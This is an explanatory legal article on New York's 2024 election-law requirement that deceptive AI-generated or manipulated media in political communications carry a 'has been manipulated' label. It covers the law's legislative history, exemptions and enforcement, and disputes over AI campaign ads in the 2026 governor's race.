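# New York's 2024 law on labelling deceptive AI media in election ads

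## How New York came to require labels on deceptive AI media in campaigns

Section 14-106 of New York's Election Law, which also governs the "paid for by" line on political advertising, requires a label on campaign material that contains convincing fakes. AGORA's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the present wording, which dates from June 2024. A person or organisation that distributes a political communication with actual knowledge that it contains "materially deceptive media" must add the notice "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". A candidate whose voice or likeness appears without the notice can ask a court for an injunction to stop the distribution and for legal costs. A campaign may still show an opponent giving a speech that never took place, provided that it adds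 the notice.

Most people would call such material a deepfake, meaning a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered by software, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The law's term, "materially deceptive media", is somewhat wider. It covers media, made or altered by any technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell from reality and that depicts something that did not happen or that someone has significantly altered. The rule can therefore cover an advertisement made with ordinary editing software as easily as one made with generative AI, and the false scene need not involve a candidate.

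By early 2024, a clip had spread through New York City in which an AI-generated voice made a party chairman seem to swear and disparage a sitting member of Congress, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NY Law Amended to Restrict AI Deceptive Practices in Elections*. Fakes of President Joe Biden drew attention in the same months, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Election Deepfake Measure at Risk in NY Budget Negotiations* (2024) noted that New York's swing districts could help decide control of the US House that November. Federal regulators had not acted, and the advocacy group Public Citizen, in *NYS Budget's Deepfake Regulations Are a Critical Measure To Protect Election Integrity* (2024), accused the Federal Election Commission of slow-walking its petition for a national rule. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that state legislatures were introducing 50 AI bills a week and that 65 were already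 pending in New York.

### A policy law inside a budget bill

New York's governor drafts the state budget and submits it as a set of bills. Some appropriate money, while others amend permanent law on subjects that may have little to do with spending. The deepfake rule was part of one of these bills, A8808, which covered transportation, economic development and the environment. According to Smith Moses' *Overhaul State Infrastructure Laws*, a page from an Albany bill tracker, the bill also created a commission for the New York waterfront and set safety rules for stretch limousines.

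Article VII of the state constitution restricts how legislators can change the governor's spending bills. They may strike or reduce an item, or add a separate one, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate budget resolution in response to the 2024-2025 Executive Budget submission*. Policy bills such as A8808 are easier to alter, and its final version omits more than a dozen parts. Bloomberg Law reported that legislators feel pressure to pass the big bills because the budget also includes things nobody wants to hold up, such as school funding. This gives the governor leverage that she lacks over a standalone bill. Hochul used the budget again in January 2026 for a further proposal on political deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026).

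### Hochul's proposal and its rival

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, submitted bill A8808 on January 17, 2024. AGORA's *New York A 8808, Part MM (Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Practices Act)* (2024) reproduces Part MM of the bill's first amended version, an "artificial intelligence deceptive practices act". Subpart A gave people new rights to sue over digital copies of their voice or likeness. Subpart B added digital fakery to existing offences such as identity theft and criminal impersonation in the penal law. It also made it a misdemeanor to create and publish a fabricated record of an identifiable person with intent to harm them. Subpart C contained the election rule.

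The governor's release, which the local site LI Life Politics reprinted as *Hochul Proposes Legislation to Allow Individuals to Seek Judicial Relief*, emphasized the criminal side of the package. In it, Hochul promised to give law enforcement "the tools it needs to go after bad actors". The election subpart, which created no crime, required a disclosure from anyone who, within sixty days of an election, knowingly published a political communication containing "deceptive media" with intent to deceive a voter or "unduly influence the outcome". The disclosure had to read "This political communication was created with the assistance of digitization". Any registered voter, or any candidate whose voice or likeness the media used, could go to court to stop a violation.

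Justin Harrison, senior policy counsel at the New York Civil Liberties Union, told Bloomberg Law that the word "digitization" was so broad that it could cover ordinary uses of technology. He expected voters' right to sue to set off a cascade of litigation, and he thought the compulsory label raised a First Amendment problem of prior restraint, meaning government control of speech before publication. His complaint about breadth applies more to the label's wording than to the duty to use it, because the bill reached only media that passed for real and depicted a false or significantly altered scene. Campaigns make nearly all their advertisements with software, so voters would have learned very little from a notice about the "assistance of digitization."

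Legislative leaders were lukewarm for a different reason. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie had opposed putting any policy items in the budget, and other lawmakers thought the subject too complicated for budget talks. Public Citizen, the Brooklyn NAACP and other groups replied in an April 1 letter that "time is of the essence" and that the difficulty of the whole problem was no excuse for doing nothing before November. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and partner organisations also called for safeguards, in *New York Groups Urge Transparency for AI-Generated and Other Political Deepfakes*.

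The letter also named a possible substitute, S8631, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced on February 23 as the New York State Senate's *New York false AI representations act* (2024), or New York FAIR Act. It would have let only the depicted candidate sue and treated a label as a defence in that lawsuit, whereas Hochul's bill required labels. Gonzalez's bill provided for fast-track hearings because of the "irreparable harm of holding elections under deceptive conditions". It cleared the Senate Elections Committee in March. Much of its wording had become law by June 7, when LegiScan's *NY S08631* (2024) shows it going to the Rules Committee without a floor vote.

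### The April 2024 law

In April, the Legislature combined the two bills in a rule enacted as subpart B of Part MM of chapter 58 of the laws of 2024. New York State Assembly bill A10260, *An Act to amend the election law* (2024), which proposed changes to the rule, reproduces its full wording. The broad definition follows Hochul's but adds a "reasonable person" standard for deciding what looks real. The label and most of the court procedure follow Gonzalez's bill.

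| | Hochul's proposal | FAIR Act (S8631) | April 2024 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 60 days before an election | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| State of mind | Knowing distribution, with intent to deceive a voter or unduly influence the election | "knew or should have known" | "knows or should know" |
| Label | "created with the assistance of digitization" | "has been manipulated" | "has been manipulated" |
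| Who may sue | Any registered voter, or the depicted candidate | The depicted candidate | The depicted candidate |
| Remedy | Court order | Court order, damages, costs and fees | Court order, costs and fees |
| Proof that the media is deceptive | No special standard | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |

Clear and convincing evidence is a standard of proof above "more likely than not" and below "beyond reasonable doubt". The April law partly addressed Harrison's fear of a flood of cases by requiring that standard and no longer letting voters sue. But it also broadened the duty to disclose, which now applied all year and no longer depended on intent to deceive. A station or website that carried someone else's fake in good faith would have had nothing to disclose under Hochul's draft, but under the April law it could break the law if it should have known the material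 was fake.

The enacted bill dropped the penal subpart, and its title lists only a civil rights subpart and an election subpart under Part MM. It also dropped the 90-day delay that Hochul had proposed for the election rule, so the new duty took effect as soon as she signed the bill.

The rule's final stage moved quickly. Public Citizen announced that state officials had confirmed a deepfake rule for the budget while the wording of the disclaimer was still open. The New York State Broadcasters Association, the trade group for the state's radio and television stations, had been fighting S8631 and two similar bills on the assumption that they were outside the budget, as it told members in *Political Artificial Intelligence Legislation Introduced*. Then, on a Wednesday night, negotiators put a political AI bill into the budget, according to the association's *NY Budget Includes Potential Political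 "AI" Liability for Stations*. Hochul's own version had been in the budget for about two months, so what surprised the association was presumably the new wording and what it meant for stations. Both chambers passed the bill on April 18 and Hochul signed it on April 20, according to FastDemocracy's *A 8808* (2024). The chambers voted on messages of necessity, which a governor uses to waive the usual three-day wait between a bill's final printing and the vote. The Senate vote was 42–17, but it covered the whole budget bill, so the count is a poor measure of support for the deepfake rule.

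### The June 2024 repair

Broadcasters began lobbying for changes at once. The New York State Broadcasters Association argued that stations could not tell whether an advertisement from outside contained AI-made material, so liability should rest with whoever created it. The news exemption seemed worthless to the association because it applied only if the newscast itself carried the statutory label. The association also feared that adjusting colour or using an excerpt from a speech might count as manipulation. It suggested that, until the law changed, stations get a written assurance from every supplier of political content and put the "manipulated" label on anything that came without one. This labelling policy would have covered genuine advertisements as well.

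The broadcasters' other objection was based on federal law. Under the no-censorship rule, a broadcaster may not alter an advertisement from a legally qualified candidate's own campaign committee, and adding a label counts as altering it. The communications law firm Lerman Senter read the April text as making broadcasters responsible for the disclosure no matter who made the advertisement, which put their state and federal duties in direct conflict. As the association itself acknowledged, stations could still edit or label advertisements from political action committees, parties and other third parties. For those advertisements, the broadcasters' only objection was the difficulty of detection.

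Assembly member Alex Bores proposed the most complete fix on May 15. His bill, A10260, would have placed the duty only on those who created the media and had actual knowledge that it was deceptive, and it would have covered any lawsuit begun on or after April 20. The Legislature chose a narrower fix that kept the duty on distributors but changed what they had to know. Gonzalez introduced it as S9678 on May 17, and Assembly member Steven Otis followed with the matching New York State Assembly bill A10402, *An Act to amend the election law* (2024).

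In the first drafts, a distributor needed "actual knowledge, which may include credible notification from a candidate", according to the successive prints in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9678B* (2024). A campaign could have written to a station, identified a fake and argued that from then on the station knew. This would have revived the stations' main complaint, that the law dragged them into fights between rival candidates. The revised print of June 2, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), omitted the phrase and added an exemption for broadcasters that run paid advertisements. The final text does not rule out using a candidate's letter to prove knowledge in court, so a convincing one may still help, but the statute does not require a judge to count it.

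The main changes between April and June were these:

| | April 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to label | "knows or should know" | "has actual knowledge" |
| News | Exempt "when the required disclosure is included" | Exempt if the report acknowledges "questions about the authenticity" of the media |
| Paid broadcasts | No exemption | Exempt if the station "can show that it has disclaimer requirements" and gave them to the buyer |
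| Platforms carrying others' content | Exempt after "a good faith effort" to check it | Exempt without that condition |
| Conflict with federal law | No general clause | No duty to "cancel, edit, or insert" labels where "inconsistent with federal law" |
| Lawsuits by candidates | "knew or should have known" | Unchanged |

The exemption for paid broadcasts is broader than it needed to be to avoid a conflict with federal law. Besides candidates' advertisements, it covers those from political action committees and parties, even though stations could lawfully have labelled these themselves. The federal-law clause also became broader, from protecting "broadcast service providers" in early drafts to protecting "entities" of any kind in the enacted version.

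The corrective amendment passed the Senate 55–6 on June 6 and the Assembly 141–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *NY S09678* (2024). Hochul signed it on June 28 as chapter 169. The broadcasters' association, in *Governor Hochul Signs New "Deceptive" Political AI Legislation*, called it "a win for broadcasters" and told stations that they did not have to investigate every political advertisement. The association had also told members, in *NY Legislature Passes Important Revisions to Political AI Law*, that the amendment would apply retroactively and end any pending cases. The enacted text does not support that claim, because it provides only that the act takes effect immediately. The clause making the changes retroactive to April 20 was in Bores's unsuccessful bill.

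Bores, who became a sponsor of the Assembly version that passed, defended both the original law and its revision in a local television report, WENY's *New law seeks to clarify AI regulations for political communications* (2024). He argued that voters had learned to distrust emails and texts but still trusted what they saw and heard, and that New York was not going to "wait for the federal government to act". On the revision, he said news outlets would not be held liable for covering a controversy over a fake, so long as they flagged it or required campaigns to disclose it.

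The amendment left two different tests of knowledge in the law. The duty to label now depends on actual knowledge, but the clause on candidates' lawsuits still refers to a defendant who "knew or should have known". That phrase comes from the FAIR Act, a bill that had no separate labelling duty and no other test of knowledge.

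## What must be labelled, by whom, and what is exempt

The labelling rule is in subdivision 5 of section 14-106. The legal publisher FindLaw reproduces the section as it stood on January 1, 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* (2026), a bill to replace the label with a ban, still treated the labelling provisions as current law on July 29. The label requirement depends on whether an advertisement is a political communication containing materially deceptive media, what the distributor knows and whether an exemption applies.

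### The three parts of the definition

Media is materially deceptive only if it looks or sounds real, shows something false, and was created or altered with technology. Whether it harms anyone's reputation is irrelevant. A campaign may therefore have to label a photograph of its own candidate's rally if it adds an invented crowd, just as it may have to label a fabricated speech by an opponent.

The test of realism is whether the media is "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person". This is an objective standard, so a candidate need not find a voter who believed the fake, and one gullible viewer's mistake would not be enough. The law does not specify how closely the reasonable person looks. A face that looks real for five seconds on a phone may look fake on a large monitor, and a judge would have to decide which matters. The better reading is that the test applies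 to the picture or sound itself, not to any caption. If a line reading "made with AI" took a clip outside the definition because it told most viewers the clip was not real, any notice would do and the wording that the law prescribes would be pointless.

The definition also covers text. A false statement on a flyer about an opponent's voting record would hardly qualify, because it does not imitate reality the way a picture does. A forged letter or a fake screenshot of a candidate's post fits the definition much better.

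The media must also depict "a scenario that did not actually occur", or one that has been altered "in a significant way". Splicing two interview answers so that a candidate seems to support a policy she opposed would probably meet this test, even without AI, as would slowing a recording until the speaker sounds drunk. Genuine footage with a false caption probably would not, because the footage itself is unaltered. The broadcasters' early worry about colour correction and short excerpts looks exaggerated, since most such edits do not change the event shown. But the law does not define "significant", and an excerpt that cuts off the second half of a sentence can reverse its meaning.

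Broadcast Law Blog's *artificial intelligence in political ads* describes a harder case from outside New York. An attack ad on YouTube used a very convincing AI likeness of Senate candidate James Talarico to read out words that apparently came from his own tweets, in what seemed to be his voice and with interjections added. Under New York's definition, the sponsor of such an ad would probably fail if it argued that the words were genuine and the change therefore insignificant. Significance matters only when someone has altered a real event, and this reading never took place.

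The requirement of technological means excludes very little. It covers software, machine learning, AI and "any other computer-generated or technological means". Taken literally, that last phrase could include a camera, so a filmed scene with actors might need the label if viewers would take it for real footage. A court would more likely interpret the phrase in light of the computer tools listed before it.

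The labelling duty applies no matter how far away the election is, so a fake that a campaign releases in February, nine months before the vote, needs a label. Some other parts of the Election Law apply only close to an election. For example, the definition of independent expenditures, which governs spending by groups that do not coordinate with a candidate, includes a test for communications that merely mention a candidate. According to the New York State Senate text, that test applies only in the 60 days before a general or special election and the 30 days before a primary. Hochul's 2026 budget would have added a ban on some deceptive media within 90 days of an election, according to the New York State Broadcasters Association's *Gov Hochul's Budget*. The proposal was Part S of the New York State Assembly's *A10005*, but the final New York State Senate print marks that part "intentionally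 omitted".

### What counts as a political communication

Section 14-106 does not define "political communication". Greenberg Traurig noted this in 2024 and wrote that people generally understand the term to mean the advertisements, pamphlets, flyers and other printed matter that campaigns and committees use.

Other provisions offer clues, and most concern paid material. Subdivision 1 requires campaigns to file copies of advertising for an election, including electronic messages that reach 500 or more members of the public. Subdivision 2 requires a "Paid for by" line on communications that a political committee spends money on. A December 2025 law extended that requirement to committees' public websites (Burns, *Bill Expanding Political Disclaimer Requirements in NYS Signed into Law*). The State Board of Elections, which administers the Election Law, has a 2018 rule on filing these copies,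 *New York Regulations § 6200.11 Disclosure of Campaign Materials*. The rule equates political communications with "campaign materials" and requires committees to submit those "purchased in connection with such election".

The law therefore clearly covers television spots, mailers, robocalls and paid online advertisements, but it is less clear whether it covers unpaid social media posts. A campaign seeking to exclude them would argue that a term should have the same meaning throughout a section, and that elsewhere in this section the term refers to things people buy.

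The wording of the deepfake rule supports the opposite view, that a political communication need not involve spending. Subdivision 2 applies to committees that "make an expenditure for a political communication", and those words would be redundant if every political communication involved spending. The deepfake rule, by contrast, applies to "any political communication". Its exemption for broadcasters covers only a station that "is paid to broadcast" a political communication, which implies that one can also be broadcast for free.

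A related bill on influencers is pending. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2437* (2025), introduced by Senator Liz Krueger, would add social media posts that a campaign pays for to the rules on filing copies and on "Paid for by" lines. Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group, argued in its *Memo of Support for S2437-A (Krueger) / A3929-B (Dinowitz)* (2025) that state law had not caught up with paid influencers, though it believed that the Board could already regulate their posts. The Senate passed the bill twice in 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S02437* (2025). It passed the bill again on March 19, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 2437*.

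The bill gives a campaign only weak evidence that the section does not yet cover even paid influencers, let alone unpaid posts. Legislators often propose bills to clarify existing rules, and this one would not change the deepfake rule.

Campaigns have paid to produce much of what they post for free. If a committee pays a studio to make a video and then uploads it to its own account, it has spent money on the communication, so the label should be required on either reading. The main uncertainty is about a private citizen who makes a fake at home and posts it without any link to a campaign. The duty applies to any "person", but a court would first have to decide whether the post was a political communication.

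Subdivisions 3 and 4 exempt buttons, bumper stickers and tiny online advertisements from the "Paid for by" line, but not from the notice about manipulation. A T-shirt with a realistic fake photograph of an opponent would still need that notice, and an advertiser could not move it from a tiny banner to a linked page.

### Who must label, and what they must know

The duty to label falls on whoever "distributes or publishes" the communication, whether an individual, a company, a campaign or another organisation. A freelance editor who makes a deepfake and gives it to a campaign does not have to label it unless the editor also publishes it. A party committee that reposts a supporter's fake may have to label it, even if the committee had no part in making it.

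Since June 2024, the distributor must also have actual knowledge that the media is materially deceptive. A campaign that orders a cloned voice plainly has that knowledge, but a volunteer who forwards a clip does not if they believe it is genuine, even carelessly. People who suspect a fake and decide not to check are harder to classify. Courts in some other areas of law treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but section 14-106 does not address this.

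It also does not address people who learn that media is deceptive only after posting it. Each airing of a television ad counts as a new distribution, so a sponsor who discovers the deception on Tuesday must label the ad when it airs on Wednesday. It is less clear whether leaving a video online counts as "distributing" it.

The New York State Broadcasters Association told its members that stations are responsible only if they know that someone has manipulated a candidate's image or voice. But the law can also require labels on fabricated scenes, such as a riot or a hospital ward.

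### The wording and format of the label

The notice must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", with the distributor choosing the word that fits. A label that says "Made with AI" would not comply. The notice has no word for fake text, so the sponsor of a forged letter would presumably call it an image.

On visual media, the notice must be easy for the average viewer to read, in the same language as the communication and no smaller than the other text. If a court reads the size rule literally, a slogan that fills half the screen would require an equally large notice. The law does not specify where in a video the notice must appear or for how long, so a campaign could argue that a few seconds at the end are enough if an average viewer has time to read it. A Spanish-language flyer needs a Spanish notice, although the statute supplies the wording only in English.

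For audio, a speaker must clearly give the notice at the beginning and end, in the language of the recording and at a pitch the average listener can easily hear. If the recording is longer than two minutes, it also needs notices in between, at intervals of no more than two minutes. A five-minute message therefore needs at least four notices, for example at the start, at two minutes, at four minutes and at the end.

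A television advertisement that combines genuine pictures with a cloned voice does not clearly fall under either set of rules. The law's examples of "auditory" communications are radio and automated telephone calls, neither of which has a screen. An on-screen notice that the audio "has been manipulated" is therefore probably enough, though a cautious campaign would also include a spoken one.

### The four exemptions

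The law exempts satire and parody from labelling but defines neither term. The rule already excludes material that no reasonable person would mistake for reality, so the exemption matters only for satire that looks or sounds real. One reading is that such satire is exempt only if viewers can tell from its content that it is satire. For example, a video of a governor cracking a bank vault might look real, but viewers would know from the absurd scene that it was a joke.

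A court could instead look to the maker's purpose and exempt a plausible fake meant as mockery, even if many voters believed it. This approach would leave little of the rule, because most attack ads ridicule their target. The issue has come up in practice. Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, reported that the campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, had called its AI videos clear examples of satire.

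News coverage is exempt if a "bona fide news reporting entity" distributes the fake and clearly acknowledges doubts about its authenticity. The outlet may do so in its own words. An outlet without actual knowledge that a clip is fake does not have to label it anyway, so the exemption mainly helps outlets that know a clip is fake and want to show it. An early New York State Assembly print of the June 2024 amendment exempted media "created for the purposes of bona fide news reporting". Read literally, that did not cover the usual case, in which a newsroom shows a fake that someone else made. The enacted wording fixed this but made the exemption depend on the outlet's status, and the law does not specify whether a podcaster or a partisan newsletter counts as a news reporting entity.

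Broadcasters and streaming services that are paid to run an advertisement are exempt if they can show that they gave each buyer disclaimer requirements consistent with the statute. They need only tell buyers to label deceptive AI material, although the New York State Broadcasters Association once described the necessary policy as a promise not to broadcast it. A station that gave a buyer its rules can run an unlabelled advertisement that it knows to be fake, and only the buyer is then in breach. The exemption does not cover material that a station airs without being paid.

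The exemption for platforms and publications, including websites, newspapers and magazines, covers "initial dissemination" of deceptive media that another "information content provider" supplied. The section does not define "initial". It might mean only the first appearance of a post, in which case the exemption would not protect a website that later promoted the post or kept it up after learning it was fake. A rival State Senate bill in 2024 would have deleted the word, but the Legislature kept it, which is a modest reason to think it limits the exemption.

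An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material provided online. If a platform's own AI tool generated the fake at a user's request, the platform might be partly responsible and lose the exemption. The definition also fits print poorly, because it covers only information received through the internet or a similar service, while the exemption expressly includes newspapers.

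### Section 230 and the no-censorship rule

Subdivision 6 leaves intact Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. New York could not have weakened it, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. A social media company that hosts a user's unlabelled fake can therefore try both the state exemption and Section 230 as defences, and Section 230 could still protect it if a court decided that its hosting was no longer "initial". Section 230 does not protect the campaign that made the fake, or a newspaper's print edition. It also covers users of online services, so a person who merely reposts a stranger's fake might rely on it. If courts accepted that defence, much of the duty on people who share fakes online would disappear.

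Subdivision 7, the federal-law clause, matters mainly because of the rule against censoring candidates' own advertisements, which the New York State Broadcasters Association traces to the federal Communications Act. The association adds that a station can neither alter nor refuse a federal candidate's own advertisement.

If a congressional candidate's committee buys a television spot with an unlabelled fake of her opponent, the no-censorship rule requires the station to run it unchanged. Subdivision 7 relieves the station of any state duty to add the notice. The committee still has to label the spot, because the no-censorship rule does not stop a campaign from labelling its own ads. If an outside group buys the same spot, the no-censorship rule does not apply, and the station has to rely on the exemption for paid broadcasts.

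### Three invented cases

Suppose that two days before a primary, thousands of voters receive a 40-second robocall that uses a convincing software clone of an Assembly candidate's voice to announce, in words she never spoke, that she has left the race. Section 14-106 expressly mentions automated telephone calls. A rival committee that ordered the call would know it was fake, so it would have to include the spoken notice at the beginning and end. A satire defence would be hard to sustain because nothing in the message signals a joke. With both notices, the call would comply with the section, but its false announcement would still reach the same voters. The case is less certain if a lone prankster placed the calls, because a court might not regard a hoax with no campaign behind it as a political communication.

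A mailer with a photograph of a candidate at a factory needs no label if the designer has only brightened the picture, removed a blemish from her face and cropped out a rubbish bin. The picture looks real and was edited with software, but it shows the visit much as it happened. It would need a label if the designer replaced an empty car park with a cheering crowd, or erased a disgraced donor who had stood beside her. Edits to an opponent's appearance are harder to classify. A campaign that makes a rival look ten years older, or darkens his skin, has not invented an event, but a judge would have to decide whether a change to a person also significantly alters the "scenario".

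A cartoon with a realistic soundtrack may be covered, because the definition includes media that is "visually or audibly" indistinguishable from reality. Suppose a campaign publishes an animation of the governor as a burglar with a sack of taxpayers' money. No reasonable person will take the drawing for footage, so the images need no exemption. But if the burglar speaks in a cloned voice that sounds exactly like the governor, the soundtrack may qualify, and the campaign would have to argue that the whole thing is satire. It would have a good argument, because the drawing makes the joke obvious. If the campaign ran the soundtrack alone as a radio spot, listeners could tell only from the words that the governor had never said them.

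## How the law is enforced, and its test in the 2026 race for governor

Section 14-106 leaves most enforcement to candidates. A candidate shown in an unlabelled fake can go to court. The labelling rule gives voters, parties and watchdog groups no right to sue, but they can complain to the State Board of Elections, which has general powers over campaign law.

### The candidate's lawsuit

Only a candidate "whose voice or likeness appears" in the offending media can sue, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Political communication*. A depicted person who is not a candidate has no claim. Gothamist reported that in 2024 Keith Wright, a former Assembly member from Harlem, blamed fraudsters using AI for a recording in which he seemed to rant about a colleague. Section 14-106 would not have helped him unless he was a candidate at the time. A candidate also cannot sue over a fake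 that harms her without depicting her. For example, if a campaign invents footage of a riot to discredit a mayor's record on crime, the mayor can sue only if her face or voice is in it.

The candidate sues whoever distributed or published the media without the depicted person's consent. The case is filed in the supreme court, which in New York is the main trial court, not the highest one. The court must be in a place where the media could "deceive and influence electors in an upcoming election". A candidate for governor could probably file in any county, while an Assembly candidate would need one that contains part of the district.

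The candidate starts the case by applying for an order to show cause, giving a judge the evidence and a proposed order. If the judge signs the order, the defendant must explain on a set date, possibly only days away, why the court should not grant relief. The case then gets an automatic calendar preference, which puts it ahead of other court business, and a faster timetable before and during the trial. The statute sets no deadline for a decision, so how quickly one comes depends largely on the judge.

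A candidate who wins can get an injunction, and can ask for reasonable court costs and attorneys' fees. The subdivision provides no damages or fine, so a candidate who could prove that a fake made her lose the election would recover nothing for the loss under this rule. For a well-funded campaign, the main financial risk is the other side's legal bill. The injunction only prohibits distributing media "in violation of this subdivision", and a video with the proper notice no longer violates it. A campaign that lost in court could presumably add the notice and post the same video again.

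### Who "should have known"

The duty to label applies only to someone who actually knows the media is fake, while the test for lawsuits also covers someone who should have known. The difference matters when someone shares a fake carelessly. Suppose a county party committee reposts a fake made by a candidate's campaign and misses obvious signs that the voice is a clone. The committee can argue that it broke no duty, because it did not actually know, and that a court cannot order a remedy for a lawful act. On this view, the words "should have known" are left over from the April version and have no legal effect.

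The depicted candidate could reasonably answer that the clause applies to *media* in violation of the subdivision, and that this media was in violation as soon as the campaign knowingly released it without a label. A court could then stop the committee from spreading it further, because the committee should have known what it was. This reading gives every word some effect, and it suits an injunction, which is meant to stop the fake from spreading. It is harder to defend if the candidate also wants the careless committee to pay her legal fees.

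In practice, the dispute may matter mostly for those fees. Once a candidate serves the committee with convincing evidence that the clip is fake, the committee will find it hard to deny actual knowledge if it posts the clip again.

### How much proof a candidate needs

The election would usually take place before a trial, so most candidates would ask for preliminary relief, an order that applies while the case is pending. The court "shall grant" it if the candidate is more likely than not to succeed and a remedy could still resolve the violation in the upcoming election. But in any action under the subdivision, the candidate must also prove the use of materially deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

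A judge who thinks a recording is 60 percent likely to be fake would have to decide how these provisions fit together. If only the lower standard applies at the early stage, the candidate gets her order. The better reading is that the judge must predict the final result, and a candidate who never shows more than a 60 percent likelihood will lose at trial. She could still win early relief if the judge expected her to produce stronger evidence later, such as a forensic report or the original recording. The higher standard applies only to the use of deceptive media. The ordinary standard presumably applies to other points, such as lack of consent.

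The subdivision's test for early relief is also generous because it omits two factors that New York judges normally consider: whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm and which side would suffer more from an order. Its requirement of a workable remedy could still defeat a candidate who sues late, because no order can recall mailers that have already been delivered.

### What the State Board of Elections can do

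The Board enforces article 14 of the Election Law, which includes section 14-106. Within the Board, only the chief enforcement counsel can investigate a suspected violation, either on a complaint or on the counsel's own initiative, according to the New York State Senate's *State board of elections; enforcement powers*. People who cannot sue can therefore still file a complaint.

It is less clear what penalty could follow from leaving out the notice about manipulation. Section 14-126 sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for failing to file a required campaign statement, and the chief enforcement counsel has to go to court to recover it, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations; penalties* (2020). FindLaw's *Violations; penalties*, current to January 2026, also includes a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation for online platforms that breach section 14-107-b, a separate provision.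 Neither penalty is for leaving out the notice.

Section 14-126 also appears to make it a misdemeanor to knowingly and willfully violate any other provision of the article. If so, an unlabelled deepfake could be a crime even though the Legislature dropped Hochul's proposed deepfake offences in 2024. But a prosecutor would have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and a campaign that sincerely thought its video was satire would deny acting willfully. The Board can investigate a missing label, but its power to obtain a civil fine for one is doubtful.

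### The Cuomo video

Former governor Andrew Cuomo's campaign caused an early controversy in the 2025 race for mayor of New York City by posting an AI-generated video of his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. It showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands while supporters shoplifted, sold drugs and drove drunk. The campaign quickly took the video down after a public backlash and said it had posted it in error, according to Gothamist.

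Cole (2026) noted in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* that the video carried a label identifying it as AI. People objected to its racist and Islamophobic stereotypes, which a label does not address. Public anger led to the video's removal, although section 14-106 would have allowed it with the right notice.

Hochul's office cited the episode in support of her unsuccessful 2026 proposal for a ban near elections. The ban would have taken effect on January 1, 2027, after her own race, according to the Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026). Meanwhile, her press office was promoting her with AI images, including a tour poster of her in a black leather jacket. A spokesperson told Gothamist that the images were not part of a campaign ad.

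### Blakeman's AI campaign

Hochul's Republican opponent in 2026 was Bruce Blakeman, the Nassau County executive. In May his campaign posted a cartoon in the style of the television comedy *South Park*, in which Hochul and Mamdani, by then mayor, defended green energy mandates at an angry town hall. The cartoon Mamdani called higher utility costs "actually a good thing", and the cartoon Hochul said that "the transition may cause temporary hardship". Neither politician had spoken those lines, but the AI voices sounded like them, according to City & State's *Hochul said what???*

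The video had no disclaimer when it first appeared. After City & State asked about it, campaign spokesperson Madison Spanodemos said that it was satire and didn't need one, but that the campaign had added one anyway. The campaign had put a "Made with AI" tag on the X post, which did not use the law's wording. Because the tag was not in the video itself, it would not have appeared on copies of the cartoon downloaded and posted elsewhere.

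More videos followed. Hughes reported that Newsday counted at least 17 between January 1 and July 17 that appeared to contain AI-generated content. They showed Hochul and Mamdani as thieves, professional movers and basketball players, among other things. Many had a disclosure at the end, though some had none. The total is therefore not a count of violations, and whether a video broke the law also depends on how realistic it was and whether it was satire.

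Blakeman was open about using AI. "You gotta use every tool in the toolbox," he said in ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026), and he compared his ads to late-night comedy. Hochul's campaign called them "straight up lying". The station showed them to voters, and one said the ads used AI to trick people. Her comment is weak evidence that the ads deceived anyone, because she already knew she was watching AI.

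On August 10, Jay Jacobs, the chair of the state Democratic Party, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections. He accused Blakeman's campaign of manipulating Hochul's image so that she seemed to say and do things she had not, and of using the required disclaimer inconsistently. The passages in City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* show that his letter relied on press reports for both points, so an investigator would still have had to review each video.

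Jacobs also argued that the state could not let a campaign spend public money on ads that broke the Election Law, and he asked both the Board and the Public Campaign Finance Board to act. Blakeman had sued to get into the state's matching funds program, which adds public money to the private donations that participating candidates raise, and had received millions of dollars from it. This argument depends on Jacobs's argument about labels, because matching funds raise no such problem if the videos were lawful satire. It would also require someone to trace public money to particular unlabelled videos, which may have cost very little to make.

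A spokesperson for the Board declined to comment. Blakeman promised to continue, saying, "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny" (Cruz, 2026, *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*).

He did so three weeks later, on September 1, with a 43-second video styled as a prescription drug commercial. AI versions of Hochul and Mamdani strolled through a sunny park, gardened, rode bicycles and chatted about making the state unaffordable, while a voiceover called Hochul a "political delusion pill". Small text throughout read "paid for by Blakeman for New York", but the video never mentioned AI, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

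### Did the videos need a label?

The dispute was mainly about realism and satire, because some other possible defences were weak. The campaign had made the videos itself, so it could not claim that it did not know how they were made. Kovac (2026) reported in *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads* that the campaign had posted the disputed ads on its own social media accounts, but this would not easily exempt them from the law as unpaid posts. The September video displayed a "paid for by" line, which suggests that the committee had spent money on it.

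The campaign could argue that a court should judge the May cartoon as a whole, and that nobody would mistake a crudely drawn town hall for a recording of a real one. The Democrats had the better argument on this point, because the law can cover a video for its realistic soundtrack alone, and City & State thought viewers could easily take the voices for real clips dubbed over the animation.

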